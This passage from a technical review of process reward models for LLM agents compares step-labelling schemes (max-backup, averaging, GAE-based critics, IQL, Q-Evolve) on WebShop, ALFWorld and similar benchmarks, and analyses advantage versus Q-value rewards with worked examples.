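4. Each PRM guides the agent through the training tasks by choosing among its candidate actions. The agent produces one trajectory per task.
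5. The base agent trains on the expert trajectories together with the trajectories from one of the PRMs.

The PRM only produces training data here, so the experiment tests whether its choices lead to trajectories worth imitating. Using the same trees for all three labels is a good control because no label benefits from extra exploration.

The agent trained with max-backup labels did best, and averaged labels did slightly better than propagated labels. The max-backup agent also beat RFT, which used the true outcome rewards to select successful trajectories. The paper plots the scores in a bar chart, but its text doesn't give the individual scores or name the environment, so we can rank the labels from the text but can't estimate how much the choice of label matters.

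RFT is a modest baseline. In the paper's main results, it scored at most 4.2 points higher than SFT, and on unseen ALFWorld tasks it scored slightly lower than SFT.

The team notes that the developers of the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 reported failures with process rewards. They argue that agents still need such rewards because agents repeat queries and get stuck in loops, and a single final reward isn't enough to diagnose these problems. RFT provides a baseline for this claim, since it trains on the agent's successes without a PRM.

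But RFT also discards failed attempts, whereas the guided procedure appears to keep its one trajectory per task whatever the reward. It uses the true rewards only in the labels that train the PRM.

The guided procedure also benefits from the exploration that built the trees. RFT might have done better with the same number of attempts. The comparison lacks a baseline that fine-tunes the agent on the best branch of each tree without using the PRM. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the search, and the PRM would be unnecessary for self-training.

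### Why averaging and copying came out close

The gap between averaged and propagated labels may be small because the two PRMs learned almost the same scores, although the paper doesn't test this. Predicting the mean of a step's labels minimizes squared error, so training on $N$ copied labels for a step is equivalent to training on their average with a weight of $N$. For action A, the best prediction is 0.25 with either kind of label.

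The same holds for cross-entropy, the loss that *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives for PRMs in mathematics. With label $y$ and predicted score $f$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y,f) = -\,y\log f - (1-y)\log(1-f)$$

The loss is linear in $y$, so its average over the labels 1, 0, 0 and 0 equals its value for a single label of 0.25.

Copied labels still give more weight to steps with many continuations and make individual training updates noisier. The equivalence also requires one copied label per continuation, and the paper doesn't explain how the team copied a reward to a step whose branches end differently. If the team kept only one branch's reward, the PRM would have had to average out the noise by generalising across similar steps.

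*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a trade-off in mathematics, where outcome labels use data more efficiently but produce less accurate value estimates than sampled continuations. The comparison in *QLASS* removes that efficiency advantage because both labels come from trees already built. Averaging's slight lead there fits the described difference in accuracy, but it gives little reason to sample continuations when complete episodes require far fewer resources.

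Many steps also have identical averaged and copied labels by construction. Below the depth where the trees stop branching, each step has a single continuation, so the averaged, copied and undiscounted max-backup labels all equal that continuation's reward.

The guided agent's small number of candidates narrows the difference further. At test time it samples two actions per step. If the self-training run did the same, two PRMs could produce different data only at steps where the two actions differed and the PRMs ranked them differently. Suppose this happens at 5% of steps. In a five-step WebShop episode, the chance of at least one different choice is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The choice of label would then leave more than three-quarters of the generated trajectories unchanged, and the expert trajectories in the training set are the same for every agent.

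### Discounting and rescaling

The max-backup label's lead is harder to interpret because the labels may differ in discounting as well as in the choice between a maximum and an average. The max-backup formula includes a discount factor of 0.9. The paper describes the other labels as the average of the final rewards and the final reward itself, without mentioning a discount.

If the team didn't discount those labels, only the max-backup PRM's labels directly favored short routes. Suppose two actions both reliably lead to a reward of 1, one after two more steps and the other after eight. Under all three schemes, both labels are 1 without discounting, and they are 0.81 and 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9. Discounting could therefore make the max-backup PRM's trajectories more efficient even if taking the maximum contributed nothing.

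Efficiency could matter a lot in these experiments. The WebShop agent can take at most five steps, and the agent in the lettuce example failed because it kept opening and closing the fridge. A discounted average would also have favoured trajectories without those loops.

In ALFWorld, max-backup and propagated labels may differ mainly in discounting. This is because the rule against exploring from zero-reward branches usually makes a step's maximum before discounting equal to its propagated label.

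The labels may also have been rescaled differently. For max backup, the team divided by the range of labels in each tree. That formula fails for undiscounted copied labels when every branch of a tree succeeds, because all the labels are then 1 and it divides zero by zero. The team must have handled such trees differently or left the copied labels unscaled, but the paper doesn't say which.

One could separate these effects by training six PRMs, one with and one without discounting for each label, and applying the same scaling rule to all of them. If discounted averages matched discounted maxima, the step penalty would explain the reported gain. If discounted maxima still did better, the result would support learning from the best continuation.

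### Averages from a pruned tree

The trees were also a poor source of averages, because the search looked for successful branches and did not sample each step evenly. Suppose a step leads to success with probability $p$. If its first continuation fails, the search stops there and the label is 0. If it succeeds, the search adds $n$ more continuations from the same step. The expected averaged label is then

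$$p \cdot \frac{1 + np}{n+1}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 3$, this is about 0.31, well below the true value of 0.5. The stopping rule ends attempts that begin badly but tests promising ones again, so some early successes lose their perfect average.

The other labels do not have this particular bias. The undiscounted maximum still has an expected value of 0.5. Copied labels are also right on average if the PRM pools one label per continuation across many similar steps. Such a step has $1 + np$ continuations on average, of which $p(1+np)$ succeed, a ratio of $p$.

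The bias doesn't necessarily reverse a ranking. With three additional attempts after a first success, a step with a 25% chance of success gets an expected average of 0.11, still below the 0.31 for a step with a 50% chance. Problems arise when the tree explores two actions unevenly.

The search can also inflate averages. Suppose that after some action the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake or find a route that always succeeds. The mistake produces one failed branch, and the good route produces one success. Because the search continues exploring along successful branches, it adds two more successes from later steps. The average over all four endings is 0.75, although the action's true value is 0.5.

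Giving the two routes equal weight would restore the correct value. Lu and colleagues prove that such weights recover the ordinary expectation if the algorithm fixes the branching and weights before what follows is known. Trees that grow only from rewarded branches break this condition.

They also measured how unequal counting affects policy gradients by comparing an unweighted gradient with a branch-weighted one on identical trees, using a fixed Qwen3-1.7B model. As the number of additional continuations rose from 0 to 15, the relative bias of the unweighted gradient grew from 0.125 to 0.488, while that of the weighted gradient stayed between 0.122 and 0.126. The experiment concerns policy updates, not PRM labels, but it shows how much bias uneven branching can introduce.

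Expert trajectories distort averages in another way. An averaged label should estimate what the agent will achieve, but the tree also includes the expert's ending. Suppose the agent can complete an expert's plan only 10% of the time. If one expert success and three continuations by the agent share a step, its expected average is

$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.1}{4} = 0.325$$

The maximum is 1, which overstates the agent's chance of success even more, but the max-backup label isn't meant to estimate that chance. So training a PRM on fresh, evenly sampled continuations by the agent alone would test averaging more fairly than this experiment did.

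These problems don't all favour max backup, and their size depends on the environment. In WebShop, an imperfect purchase usually earns some reward, so the stopping rule applies less often than in ALFWorld. Although the stopping rule biases averaged labels more than copied ones, averaging still performed slightly better than copying.

### Small tests and one base model

*QLASS* reports no repeated training runs or error bars for the comparison. Its ALFWorld test set has 134 unseen tasks. For an agent that solves 70% of them, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is

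$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{134}} \approx 0.04$$

or four percentage points. Testing two agents on the same tasks can make their difference more precise, but a slight lead for averaging over copying could still be chance. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. In the WebShop experiments of Liu and colleagues, success rates over three runs had a reported spread of one to three points.

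The experiment also uses one small model from 2023, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 0 in ALFWorld before fine-tuning and depended heavily on expert examples. A label that highlights rare successes may be especially useful to such an agent. A stronger agent succeeds more often, so its best and average continuations tend to be closer together.

Work on mathematics gives the max-backup result some indirect support. After Zhang and colleagues filtered their data, the hard label outperformed success fractions, and they believe noise had hidden the difference. The same could be true of agent data, but their filter relies on locating a solution's first error and has no obvious counterpart for agents that can undo mistakes.

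AgentRM, a reward model for agents released in February 2025, studies whether such models transfer between tasks. It covers nine agent tasks and compares three ways of building the reward model, using values from tree search, implicit rewards or a language model as a judge. These methods differ both in what the model learns from and in how it produces a score, so comparing them can help a developer choose a system but doesn't isolate the effect of labelling steps with a maximum rather than an average.

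Its transfer experiments are more relevant to self-training. When the developers fine-tuned the agent on one task, it improved only on that task. When they fine-tuned the reward model on one task and used it to guide the agent, the agent improved on most of the other tasks too. A reward model may therefore learn something about good actions that holds across environments, even where imitating successful trajectories does not transfer. That would make a PRM useful for generating training data in new environments, where developers have no expert trajectories and have not yet built trees.

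## Learning step values with a critic

Labelling steps by sampling continuations takes many extra turns and requires an environment that developers can restore to an earlier state. Developers can instead train a critic, the kind of state-value model that PPO uses, and label a step from the critic's predicted value of the next state without playing out the rest of the episode. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the label depends partly on a model's own estimate of a neighbouring step.

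### From one-step errors to GAE

The temporal-difference (TD) error of a step is its reward plus the change in the critic's estimate $V$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When the shopping agent opens the rubber pair, the true value rises from 0.65 to 0.9. A perfect critic gives a TD error of 0.25, which is the action's advantage. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that with the policy's true values, the TD error equals the advantage on average. If the critic is wrong about the next state, its mistake enters the label every time the agent takes the step, so averaging over more episodes won't remove it.

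One remedy is to use real rewards for $k$ steps and consult the critic only after that:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{\,j}\, r_{t+j}\Big) + \gamma^{\,k}\, V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages these estimates over all $k$, with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$. The average simplifies to a sum of TD errors:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

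Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the step's own TD error, while setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the actual return minus $V(s_t)$ because the later estimates cancel out.

Suppose the agent starts from the results page, opens the rubber pair, selects the colour and buys, for a reward of 1 with no discounting. The critic values the results page correctly at 0.65 but undervalues the next two states, at 0.5 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 1.

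| Step | Critic's value before the step | $\lambda = 0$ (TD error) | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the rubber pair | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Select the colour | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Buy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The entry for the first step with $\lambda = 0.5$ is −0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

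With $\lambda = 0$, the critic's mistake makes the best action on the results page look harmful in every episode. With $\lambda = 1$, the first step gets 0.35 here, but only 0.10 in the 40% of episodes where the agent forgets the colour and scores 0.75. Weighted by how often they occur, these values average to the correct 0.25. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore reduces noise from later actions but adds bias from the critic.

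Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. In experiments on simulated robots, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that training progressed faster at first with small values of $\lambda$ but reached better final performance with larger ones.

Adding $V(s_t)$ back to the advantage turns it into a label for the step's Q-value. For an undiscounted episode that ends at step $T$ with reward $R$, this label is

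$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(s_{t+k}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t} R$$

In the example, the label for opening the rubber pair is 0.50 with $\lambda = 0$, 0.70 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1 with $\lambda = 1$. The label at $\lambda = 1$ is the propagated-outcome label. GAE thus blends the copied final reward with the critic's estimates of the states in between.

### Xi's AgentPRM

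Xi's AgentPRM, from November 2025, builds such labels from plain trajectories. The PRM acts as its own critic:

1. The agent makes 16 complete attempts at each training task.
2. The PRM, $M_\phi$, scores every step of a trajectory.
3. The difference between consecutive scores gives each step's TD error: $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_\phi(s_t,a_t) - M_\phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$.
4. GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ turns the TD errors into advantages. Adding the previous step's score gives the label. The last step's label is the outcome reward itself.
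5. The PRM trains on these labels, with a second loss for the change in value between steps. The updated PRM then labels the next batch.

The third step works only if actions have predictable effects, because the previous step's score equals the value of the current state only under that condition. Taken literally, the formulas also count the final reward twice, once as $r_T$ and once in the PRM's score for the last action. The code presumably sets the value after the end of the episode to zero, as standard GAE does.

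In this design, $\lambda$ has to be well above zero. With $\lambda = 0$ and no discounting, the label of every step but the last would equal the PRM's current score for that step, so there would be no error to learn from. With $\lambda = 0.95$, most of a label in a short episode comes from the outcome. Xi and colleagues limit WebShop episodes to six turns, so the final reward has a weight of at least $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ in every label, which makes the bootstrapped labels close to labels copied from the outcome. Their other two environments allow 20 turns, where the weight can fall to $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$.

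The main test uses the PRM to guide a beam search. At width 8×8, the search keeps the eight highest-scoring partial trajectories, samples eight next actions for each and scores all 64. It returns the finished trajectory with the highest PRM score, without access to the true reward. Because the search can finish several trajectories before choosing one, it could make several purchases in a real shop.

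The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and in TextCraft the agent crafts Minecraft items from recipes. WebShop and TextCraft scores are success rates, and BabyAI scores are average rewards, all multiplied by 100.

| Method | WebShop, 2×2 | WebShop, 4×4 | WebShop, 8×8 | BabyAI, 8×8 | TextCraft, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
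| PRM on propagated outcomes | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Xi's AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Without a search, the fine-tuned agent scored 46.0 in WebShop, 67.4 in BabyAI and 29.8 in TextCraft.

The 21.5-point gap in WebShop is the largest in the paper and too large to be chance, even with only 100 test tasks. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same comparison gave 62.5 against 57.5, and in BabyAI the two PRMs nearly tied at this width with both agents. The large gap is partly due to the propagated-outcome PRM, which fell from 59.0 to 54.5 as the search widened, while AgentPRM kept improving. A wider search gives a PRM more chances to select a candidate that it scores too highly.

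The WebShop labels differ so little from copied ones that bootstrapping is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The second loss may also contribute to the gap, because only AgentPRM used it.

### Bootstrapped labels against sampled continuations

Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with Monte Carlo labels, for which the agent attempted each task once and then sampled 16 continuations from every step. The table shows how many tokens this took relative to AgentPRM, and the results of two tests of each PRM. Best-of-64 picks one of 64 complete attempts by the PRM's score for the last step. The mathematics problems are at grade-school level.

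| Task | Tokens for Monte Carlo labels | Beam 8×8, Monte Carlo | Beam 8×8, TD | Best-of-64, Monte Carlo | Best-of-64, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.9× | 70.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| BabyAI | 2.8× | 88.3 | 89.8 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Mathematics | 1.5× | 70.1 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 74.7 |

The saving in tokens would be much larger for long episodes. Running an episode of $n$ turns with 16 continuations from each step except the last takes about $n + 8n(n-1)$ turns, while 16 separate attempts take $16n$. The continuations therefore require about 2 times as many turns for a five-turn episode and about 50 times as many for a 100-turn episode.

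The scores are weaker evidence that bootstrapped labels are better. The Monte Carlo labels were hard labels, set to 1 if any of the 16 continuations succeeded, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a critic gives better labels than averaging the continuations' outcomes does.

The baseline also had less varied data. In WebShop, one attempt per task yields about five labelled steps, while 16 attempts yield about 80. This difference may matter more than the labels themselves. Best-of-64 uses only the score of the last step, where both kinds of label should equal the outcome reward because nothing remains to sample. Yet the TD version led by almost ten points in mathematics. Its PRM was trained on 16 finished solutions to each problem, while the baseline's was trained on one.

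In WebShop, the 5.5-point lead in beam search is also smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about six points for two independent tests of 100 tasks each. AgentPRM matched or slightly beat the Monte Carlo PRM with roughly half the compute, and the compute saving is more reliable than the improvement in score.

### The PPO runs

Xi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO in BabyAI and TextCraft, using scores from the different reward models. They report steadier and faster improvement with AgentPRM than with the other models, but give learning curves rather than final scores.

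According to the appendix, they used the PRM's score for the final step as the reward for the whole trajectory. AgentPRM therefore replaced the environment's outcome reward, and the agent received no separate reward for intermediate steps. The runs suggest that training on step labels can make a PRM better at scoring finished episodes, but they don't test whether its scores for intermediate steps help in reinforcement learning.

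### A maximum without unseen actions

AgentPRM's labels estimate how well the current policy will do. A critic could instead estimate the value of the best next action, as a max-backup label does, by training on this target:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

For an LLM agent, $a'$ could be any piece of text, and the training data contains only a few of the possibilities. A critic's estimates for the others may be far off, and taking the maximum favors overestimates. *QLASS* avoids this by taking the maximum only over actions in its tree, but that requires several attempts from the same state.

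Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to approximate the maximum from a fixed set of trajectories. Their method, **implicit Q-learning (IQL)**, trains two functions. The state value $V$ learns from the Q-values of actions that occur in the data, with an asymmetric squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big|\; u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

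The error has weight $\tau$ if an action is worth more than $V$, and $1-\tau$ if it is worth less. With $\tau = 0.5$, the errors count equally and $V$ settles at the mean. With $\tau = 0.9$, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so $V$ moves up towards the values of the better actions. Statisticians call the resulting value an expectile. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the actions in the data. The calculation never uses the value of an action outside the data.

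On the results page, opening the leather pair is worth 0.4 and opening the rubber pair 0.9. If these two values stay fixed, $V$ depends on $\tau$ and on how often each action occurs:

| $\tau$ | $V$ if half the data opens the rubber pair | $V$ if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

A rare good action therefore has less influence than it would under a true maximum. Values of $\tau$ close to 1 bring $V$ nearer to the maximum but make training harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a balance between using the best observed actions and resisting noise in a finite sample.

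The second function, $Q$, learns from $V$ with an ordinary squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

This separation keeps luck in the environment from inflating an action's value. For the product that is in stock a quarter of the time, $Q$ settles at the true value of 0.25, while the max-backup label from four attempts averaged 0.68.

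IQL helped most where good behaviour was scattered across many mediocre trajectories. It was compared with a method that estimates the values of the policy that produced the data and then improves that policy once. In six maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, where a policy has to join parts of different routes, IQL scored a total of 378 and the other method 125. In nine locomotion tasks, many with nearly optimal trajectories in the data, IQL scored 692 and the other method 685.

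Language agents offer fewer chances to combine trajectories in this way. Most of their states occur only once in the data, with a single action, and the expectile of a single value is that value for any $\tau$. In a predictable environment, a critic that memorised such data would label every step with the discounted final reward of its own trajectory, again just copying the outcome. IQL therefore also depends on the critic generalising across similar histories.

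### Q-Evolve

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization*, applied IQL to language agents in June 2026 under the name **Q-Evolve**. After supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories, each round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks. The data for the round consists of these attempts and the expert trajectories.
2. Simple rules add penalties: −0.3 for a badly formatted response, −0.2 for an invalid action and −0.1 for an action that changes nothing.
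3. A critic learns $V$ and $Q$ from this fixed data with a weighted form of IQL.
4. GAE turns the critic's values into an advantage for each step, which serves as its process reward.
5. The agent trains on the same data, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the others.

The experts supply successes that a weak agent would rarely reach, and the agent's own attempts show the critic the mistakes this agent makes. The rules need only the text of the next observation. They would probably miss the agent that kept opening and closing the fridge, because each of those actions is valid and changes something.

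Critics are hard to train in this setting. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) observe in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* that most recent RL methods for LLMs avoid critics, which take a lot of compute at that scale and often fail when rewards are sparse and the reasoning is long. Early in training, most of a critic's targets are its own unreliable estimates, and only the last step has a real reward.

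Q-Evolve therefore gives more weight to steps with better information. The formula appears in Papernotes' *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization*, a third-party summary of the paper:

$$w_t = 0.5\left(\frac{t}{T} + d\right) + 0.5$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the trajectory ended with a reward above zero and 0 otherwise. The weight ranges from about 0.5 at the start of a failure to 1.5 at the end of a success. The extra weight on successes makes the critic overestimate values somewhat wherever it pools similar histories. For example, if half of a group of similar final steps succeed, their weighted average is 0.6 instead of 0.5. In WebShop, most imperfect purchases earn partial credit, so $d$ does little to separate good episodes from bad ones.

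The advantages use only the environment's reward, not the rule-based penalties. According to Papernotes, including the penalties in the advantages lowered performance. The penalties still have an indirect effect, because the critic's values include expected penalties from later steps.

These advantages also have a stricter baseline than usual. The critic's $V$ is an upper expectile, which gives more weight to the better actions in the data, and an action's value must exceed it to get a positive label. If $V$ for the results page is 0.85 rather than the policy's average of 0.65, actions with values of 0.9 and 0.4 have advantages of +0.05 and −0.45 instead of +0.25 and −0.25.

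The policy update uses PPO's clipped formula with two changes. The advantages come from the labelled data, so the agent plays no new episodes during the update. The clipping also allows larger decreases in probability than increases. With illustrative limits of 0.4 for decreases and 0.2 for increases, the incentive to lower a bad action's probability from 10% ends at 6%, while the incentive to raise a good action's probability from 10% ends at 12%. A penalty also keeps the agent close to a reference model. These limits matter because the critic's values are reliable only near the data it learned from. The agent then collects new attempts for the next round, and the critic trains again.

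### Q-Evolve against QLASS

The table compares the two methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with average reward multiplied by 100.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *QLASS* | 70.3 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Q-Evolve | 70.5 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 79.4 |

ALFWorld accounts for about four-fifths of the lead, and in WebShop the two methods are practically equal. They differ more in how many environment steps they use to collect data. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that Q-Evolve reached a score of 90 in ALFWorld with about 20,000 steps, while *QLASS* used 600,000. Q-Evolve also doesn't need to restore earlier states, which *QLASS* must do to grow its trees.

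This comparison doesn't show that a critic's labels are better than max-backup labels, because the systems differ in almost every other respect. *QLASS* leaves the fine-tuned agent unchanged and uses the PRM to choose between two candidate actions at test time. Q-Evolve changes the agent over two rounds in ALFWorld and three in WebShop. It also uses the rule-based penalties and reuses the expert trajectories in every round. The *QLASS* scores are identical to those in the original paper, so they may come from attempts selected by true reward.

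The ablations show how much depends on the use of the labels. Papernotes gives these ALFWorld scores for a single round:

| Version | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.9 | 86.6 |
| Without rule-based penalties | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Without weighted IQL | 83.6 | 76.1 |
| Without GAE | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Different policy update (advantage-weighted regression) | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| No policy update, critic ranks candidate actions | 58.6 | 59.0 |

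Kostrikov and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression as the update with IQL. It imitates every action in the data with a weight of $e^{A}$ (up to a scaling factor), which is small for bad actions but never negative, so it can't directly lower the probability of a bad action. Replacing it with the clipped update raised the scores by 19 to 24 points, more than Q-Evolve's lead over *QLASS*.

Among the parts that produce the labels, GAE made the largest difference, at 12 to 14 points. Without it, each advantage depends on the critic's estimates for a single step, as in the $\lambda = 0$ column of the shoe example. The penalties made a difference of about four points, not much more than the standard error of three points for a test of this size.

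In the last row, the agent keeps its original weights and the critic only chooses among its proposed actions, which is how *QLASS* uses its PRM. This scored 60.0 and 67.2, below plain supervised fine-tuning, whereas the same kind of guidance helped greatly in *QLASS*. Papernotes attributes the failure to candidate actions and states unlike the critic's training data. The structure of that data may also have contributed. A tree contains several actions from the same state, so a PRM trained on its labels learns to compare alternatives, while separate trajectories rarely offer two actions with the same history. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Xi's AgentPRM also learned from separate trajectories and guided a search well.

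With a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhang, Fang and colleagues compared one round of Q-Evolve with online RL in ALFWorld:

| Training | Environment steps | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| SFT, then PPO | 320,000 | 72.6 | 77.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 320,000 | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| Q-Evolve | 13,000 | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Q-Evolve did much better with about 4% of the interaction. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it also scored highest in all three environments, including 90.3 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, where the best alternative scored 81.3. But the comparison with PPO is weak evidence about bootstrapping, because PPO also learns a critic and typically computes its advantages with GAE. Q-Evolve differs mainly in that it keeps learning from expert trajectories after the initial fine-tuning and makes many updates from a small, fixed set of attempts.

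## Rewarding the change in value instead of the value

A PRM can predict either a step's Q-value or its advantage, the change in expected reward that the step brings. The better choice depends on whether developers use the scores to rank actions or add the scores up over an episode.

### Ranking actions

Candidate actions in the same state share the same state value, so subtracting it doesn't change their order:

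$$A^{\pi}(s,a_1) - A^{\pi}(s,a_2) = Q^{\pi}(s,a_1) - Q^{\pi}(s,a_2)$$

On the shop's results page, opening the rubber pair scores 0.5 higher than opening the leather pair with either type of score. *QLASS* and Choudhury use their PRMs only to compare actions like this, so their choice of score matters only if a model learns one type more accurately than the other.

A beam search also compares actions from different states. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, give an example with two partial solutions and three possible next steps for each:

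| Partial solution | Chance of success before the step | Q-values of the next steps | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.70 | −0.05, −0.10, +0.10 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 | +0.20, +0.05, −0.05 |

A search that keeps two candidates and ranks them by Q-value will keep the steps scoring 0.70 and 0.55. Both continue the first solution, and the 0.55 step made success less likely. The search drops the second solution, although its best step raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding half of each step's advantage to its Q-value changes the top two scores to 0.75 and 0.60, one from each solution. The step with a Q-value of 0.55 is still more likely to succeed than the one at 0.50 if the policy finishes from there. The reason to keep the 0.50 step instead is variety, since two continuations of the same partial solution may share a flaw.

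### Adding up scores

Step scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns to maximise their sum. Q-values work badly for this because each one already includes the reward expected from the rest of the episode, so an agent can collect that expected reward repeatedly by staying in a promising state.

Suppose the shopping agent opens the rubber pair, selects the colour and buys the pair. The Q-values of these three actions are 0.9, 1 and 1. Another agent clicks back and forth between the product page and the description ten times before selecting the colour. If these clicks don't affect the eventual purchase, each has a Q-value of 0.9 and an advantage of zero.

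| Episode | Outcome reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | 1 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Ten extra clicks, then the same purchase | 1 | 11.9 | 0.35 |

Discounting the scores by 0.9 per step narrows the gap, but the slower episode still earns 6.8 and the direct one 2.6.

The two sums of advantages are equal for a general reason. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any policy $\mu$, good or bad, can replace the original rewards without changing which policy is best. The proof is short if actions have predictable effects, there is no discounting and the only reward is $R$ at the last step $T$. An action is then worth as much as the state it leads to, so

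$$A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = V^{\mu}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_t) \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad A^{\mu}(s_T,a_T) = R - V^{\mu}(s_T)$$

In the sum over an episode, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These values cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = R - V^{\mu}(s_1)$$

The starting value $V^{\mu}(s_1)$ depends on the task but not on what the agent does, so the sum ranks episodes of the same task exactly as the outcome reward does. Both shopping episodes get $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$. In an unpredictable environment, the equation holds on average. If $J$ is a policy's expected total reward and $J_{A^{\mu}}$ its expected sum of advantages, then

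$$J_{A^{\mu}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The cancellation doesn't require accurate values. With any function $\Phi$ in place of $V^{\mu}$, the rewards sum to $R - \Phi(s_1)$. Rewarding differences between a PRM's scores therefore leaves the best policy unchanged even if the scores are wrong, as long as the last step's reward uses the true outcome. Ng, Harada and Russell studied rewards of this form in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. RewardFlow, which pools outcomes across trajectories that reach the same state, rewards agents this way.

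A PRM that predicts advantages directly doesn't offer this protection, because its errors may not cancel. The protection also disappears if the PRM's final score replaces the outcome. The sum is then $\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$, where $s_{T+1}$ is the state after the last action, and the agent can raise it by reaching endings that the PRM overrates.

### A case where Q-values mislead

Q-values can fail in ways other than lingering. Jia and colleagues construct an example in which every episode has exactly two steps. The agent first moves to state $b$ or $c$, which earns no reward, and then takes a good or a bad action there. The policy $\mu$, whose Q-values serve as scores, goes to $b$ but would take the bad action in either state, so its Q-value is 0 for going to $b$ and 1/2 for going to $c$.

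| Episode | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$, good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| $b$, bad action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| $c$, good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| $c$, bad action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to $c$ and misses a third of the achievable reward. The sum counts most of the reward in $c$ twice, once in advance and once when the agent collects it. Going to $b$ earns no credit in advance because $\mu$ would not collect the reward there. The advantages along each path sum to its true reward because the value of $\mu$ at the start is zero.

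But advantages don't help an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Going to $c$ has an advantage of 1/2 and going to $b$ has an advantage of 0, so such an agent also ends up in $c$. The guarantee holds only for an algorithm that maximises the whole sum. Many language model projects learn a Q-function in place of the reward, which Jia and colleagues call theoretically incorrect. Their proof supports this for summed rewards but doesn't apply to methods that only rank actions.

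### Outcome rewards and true step rewards

Their other main theorem asks how much an algorithm loses if it sees only the total reward of each trajectory instead of the true reward of every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie fit a model of step rewards to the totals:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\tau} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R_\tau \Big)^2$$

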